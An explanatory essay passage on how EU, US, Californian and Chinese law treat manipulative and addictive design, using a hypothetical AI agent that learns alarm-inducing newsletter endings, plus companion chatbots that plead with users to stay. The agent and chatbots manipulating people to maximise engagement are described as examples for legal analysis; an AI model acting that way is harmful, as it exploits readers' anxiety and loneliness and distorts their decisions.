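- Someone sells, supplies or uses the system.
- It deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
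- The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The newsletter clearly meets the first condition. On the second, the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025) define manipulative techniques as those that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. These techniques typically exploit biases or psychological vulnerabilities. The ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist. A chatbot that makes users feel guilty for leaving could therefore qualify.

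The guidelines also cover systems that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. A system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn good ratings in training based on human feedback. An agent that learns from return visits may pick them up in much the same way. An exception applies to "merely incidental" manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. The newsletter's owner took no such precautions, and a month of alarming endings is unlikely to count as incidental.

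The company's lawyers would reply that the Act includes the word "purposefully", and that the Commission itself wants the bans interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, so the EU's Court of Justice may agree with the lawyers.

An influence can change what people do without meeting the third condition. In the invented tests, the alarming ending brought back about 300 extra readers, and the concrete subject line about waking at 3 a.m. persuaded about 300 extra people to open an email. The legal difference is whether readers could still make an informed decision.

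Under the guidelines, people make an informed decision only if they understand their options and the risks, and sometimes how the system may affect their behaviour. Material distortion has to go beyond lawful persuasion. The European Commission encourages companies to disclose how their systems work and give users some control, so that they stay within lawful persuasion. The subject line accurately described the article. The headache ending was true, but it withheld the advice readers needed to judge their own risk. Its accuracy may not be a defence, because EU consumer law, on which the guidelines draw, can treat accurate information as misleading if its presentation distorts a decision.

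Regulators normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. Like an average score, this test could hide the problem entirely if a chatbot flatters only 2 per cent of its users. The guidelines therefore allow regulators to consider specific individuals when the manipulation is personalised.

The harm condition is the hardest to meet. Short and reversible effects may fall below the threshold unless they happen often, so one bad night would probably not count, but months of insomnia might. A better argument is that the advice to see a doctor is missing, so a reader with a dangerous headache might wait for the next issue instead of seeing one.

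The guidelines give a similar example, in which a well-being chatbot encourages some users to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if the chatbot exploits those users' vulnerabilities and the provider could reasonably expect some of them to follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, even though the provider wanted to make people healthier. A regulator would not have to wait until a newsletter reader was harmed, but it would need evidence that readers were likely to delay seeing a doctor.

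Article 5(1)(b) separately covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires no manipulative technique, but the system must still materially distort behaviour and be at least reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An agent that sent its worst endings to anxious subscribers would fall under it only if their anxiety amounted to a disability or the agent exploited another listed vulnerability. The airline customer who mentioned that money was tight might not qualify either, because the situations described in the guidelines are fairly lasting ones, such as extreme poverty. The law is therefore narrowest for the kinds of customer circumstances to which chatbots adapted most readily in matched-message tests.

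### Platforms and the case against TikTok

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. However, it excludes practices already covered by the EU's main consumer and data protection laws, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains.

The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess the risks that their design and algorithms create, including risks to users' mental health (Article 34), and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them (Article 35). The Commission can therefore act without proving that the platform intended to hook users, or that a particular user came to harm.

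The Commission is testing these duties on TikTok. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay put users into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive use. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that the Commission was not satisfied with TikTok's screen-time tools because users can easily dismiss them. The Commission suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks, including at night, and changing the recommender.

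TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". It could be fined up to 6 per cent of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for $186 billion in turnover in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

Isola (2026) reports in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that further preliminary findings about the protection of minors followed in July. That month, the Commission raised similar objections to scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations on Facebook and Instagram, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*.

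The finding of November 2026 is the closest to engagement-optimising agents because it concerns what the system learns about a person. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when that is videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok neither assessed this risk adequately nor did enough to reduce it. All these findings were still preliminary in November, so none had yet forced TikTok to change its design or pay a fine.

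Article 40 of the DSA also lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. The Commission's detailed rules give A/B test results as an example of such data. These results could show which variants a platform tried and rejected, but not how people felt about them, unless the platform had measured that.

None of this would reach the health newsletter, which has 10,000 subscribers and publishes its own articles instead of hosting other people's.

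### A proposed law for every trader

The Digital Fairness Act would apply to businesses of any size that sell to consumers. The Commission published the proposal on 11 November 2026, and at the start of December the European Parliament and the member states' governments had yet to take positions on it. The rules would apply a year after the law entered into force. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September to protect children online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

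Article 10 of the proposal would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". Unlike the DSA's ban, it would cover every trader with an online interface, including the newsletter's website, though the owner could argue that the last line of an email is text and not part of an interface.

The proposal would also replace the EU's existing law on unfair commercial practices. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that continuing to use a service would then expressly count as a "transactional decision". A company that kept people reading by unfair means could not defend itself by saying they had bought nothing. Vulnerability could also arise from a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair someone's judgement. That would describe a subscriber waiting for test results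 much better than the AI Act's list does.

Article 17 regulates addictive features directly. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) lists four kinds that adults would have the right to switch off:

- autoplay and other uninterrupted consumption without regular stopping points
- notifications unconnected to the user's own activity
- rewards for using a service at set times or more often
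- features that simulate a personal relationship.

Minors should not have these features at all. A regulator would only have to show that the off switch was missing. It would not need to prove that the feature was likely to distort anyone's decision, as National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* explains.

This test's simplicity also limits it. The sentence "Tomorrow: which ones" fits none of the four categories. A companion app that begged users to stay would have to let them turn off its simulated relationship, but a user who left it on could still hear the plea every night.

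Some members of the European Parliament object that an off switch makes users responsible for turning off features designed to overcome their resistance. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak calling the opt-out a "historic mistake". The Social Democrats want addictive features to stay off until a user explicitly asks for them. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, also argues that the proposal leaves too much to users.

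They have a good case, since a company could make the switch hard to find. The proposal's ban on circumvention would make such a layout illegal, but someone would have to notice the layout before the ban could be enforced. If the features were off by default, the company would need to persuade people to turn them on, and a regulator could examine how it did so.

Article 34 may do more for enforcement than any of the bans. It would let a court or regulator order a business to provide evidence of how a practice is designed, how it works and how it affects consumers. Under such an order, the newsletter's owner would have to hand over the test in which the alarming ending won. If a business refused, that could count against it.

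### Design on trial in Los Angeles

American claimants have relied mostly on older product liability and negligence law. Their main obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Claimants therefore argue that the service's design injured them, whatever the posts contained.

The first of these cases against social media companies to reach a jury in Los Angeles was brought by a young woman, known in court as K.G.M., who had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood. She said that features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications had made her compulsively dependent and contributed to depression and suicidal thoughts. Meta, which owns Instagram, blamed other difficulties in her life, and YouTube denied that it was a social media service. TikTok and Snap, which she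 had also sued, settled before the trial.

On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn users of the danger, and that this was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in compensation, 70 per cent of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal, and Meta also rejected the verdict. A central legal question for the appeal courts is whether design can be separated from content, since endless scrolling only keeps people on a feed if it has content to show them.

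This verdict rested on negligence, though people often describe such cases as being about defective products. The judge had earlier rejected strict product liability, under which the claimant would not have had to prove carelessness. In related federal litigation, a judge considered the features one at a time in 2023. She allowed claims about weak parental controls and a lack of tools for limiting one's own use, but held that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds and engagement-driven recommendations. The same feature may therefore support a claim in one American court and not in another.

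A verdict for one person also cannot establish how often these features cause harm. The jurors had to decide whether negligence was a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s injuries, not whether infinite scroll harms the average teenager. The trial was a test case for many similar lawsuits, and juries may decide differently for other plaintiffs.

Section 230 protects services from liability for other people's words, so it would probably not help the newsletter, whose agent writes its own text. But American courts are reluctant to treat ideas as defective products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The court refused to hold the publisher liable. A subscriber frightened by a headache article would have a much weaker claim.

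Chatbots may fall somewhere between speech, like a book, and a product, like a machine. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.ai after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court will use this case to decide whether a chatbot's plea to a user not to leave is a design defect or an expression of an idea.

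### Dependence on companion chatbots

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, regulates chatbots that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

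The law barely addresses dependence. An earlier version would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, but legislators removed this requirement. As passed, the law requires a claimant to show that a notice, procedure or reminder was missing. A companion app that provided all of them could still tell adults every night that it would be lonely without them.

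China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, treat dependence as a problem in its own right. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft prohibited providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence and intervene in extreme cases. Under the draft, emotional companion services also had to offer an easy way to exit and could not obstruct users who wanted to leave.

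A ban on designing chatbots to create dependence might not cover a company whose chatbot learned by itself to use loneliness to keep people talking. The duty to let people leave is much easier to check, because an inspector can say goodbye 200 times and count how many replies try to prolong the conversation. Checking for dependence requires the provider to monitor users' emotions, and an engagement-optimising agent could exploit that information.

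### What has to be proved

The table compares the regimes. For China, it uses the 2025 draft.

| Law | What someone must prove | Kind of test | The newsletter's headache ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A manipulative technique, distorted behaviour and likely significant harm | Objective or effect | Banned only if serious harm is likely, for example from delayed treatment |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploitation of age, disability or social or economic situation, with distortion and likely significant harm | Objective or effect | Probably legal |
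| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Inadequate assessment or reduction of a systemic risk | Failure to assess or act | Not covered |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | An interface likely to deceive or manipulate | Design and likely effect | Unclear |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (proposed) | A listed feature without an off switch | Design | Probably legal |
| US negligence law | Careless design that was a substantial factor in the claimant's injury | Design and effect | Liability unlikely |
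| California's SB 243 | A missing notice, procedure or reminder, and an injury | Design and effect | Not covered |
| China's draft rules | Dependence as a design goal, or a missing safeguard | Intent or design | Not covered |

Only the Chinese rule on design goals depends on what the provider wanted. The other rules don't, which suits agents that find tactics by themselves, but they have other difficulties. Tests of effect need evidence about people's decisions and health, which could come from a held-out group but not from a log of clicks. Design tests avoid the need for that evidence by naming features in advance, so they miss new tactics that the agent finds. A duty to assess risk can in principle cover new tactics, but a company can meet it with a thorough report and a modest remedy unless the regulator has enough data to challenge both.

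### Are the harm thresholds too high?

Critics of the AI Act can point out that its ban could miss small harms spread across many people, even when the total damage is great. If alarming endings make a million readers each lose an hour's sleep a month, no individual loss is likely to be significant. The guidelines treat the number of people affected as relevant, but they also require the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case.

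Without a high threshold, companies could face disproportionate fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover for an annoying advert, and the ban could deter them from useful persuasion, such as encouraging smokers to quit. Existing EU consumer law also covers lesser cases, since an authority need only show that a practice is likely to affect the average consumer's decision, not that it causes significant harm. According to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Apple, Google and TikTok made a broader version of this argument against the Digital Fairness Act, telling the Commission that EU law already covers the harms in question.

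That is only partly true. The DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces does not apply to businesses that aren't platforms, and under consumer law, authorities have had to argue about distortion case by case. The slow progress against TikTok also counts against the companies' argument. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) argues that meaningful reform needs binding design rules. *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) traces manipulative and addictive design to business models that depend on engagement. If this is right, banning features one at a time will leave the underlying incentive in place.

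### Do design rules burden lawful speech?

Editors choose what to publish and in what order, so a rule about feeds may also restrict expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own standards as protected speech. It expressly left open whether this protection covers an algorithm that responds only to how users behave. An engagement-optimising agent comes very close to that description, since it applies no standard of its own for what deserves attention.

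The usual reply is that a rule requiring a pause after an hour or a switch for autoplay applies regardless of what the videos contain. This is persuasive for the features in the February case against TikTok, but less so for a newsletter, where the tactic consists of words. A law against ending health articles on a frightening fact would also prohibit an honest warning about a contaminated medicine, and publishers unsure what the law prohibits might leave such warnings out.

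The November case against TikTok is harder to categorise. The Commission objects to endless repetition, and a limit on similar videos in a row could apply to football as well as to sadness. But it is most concerned about repeated videos on sadness, isolation or body image. To protect the viewers of those videos in particular, TikTok would have to classify lawful videos by subject and show fewer of some. A classifier could easily mistake a video about recovering from depression for one that makes it worse, and keep it from the people it was made for.
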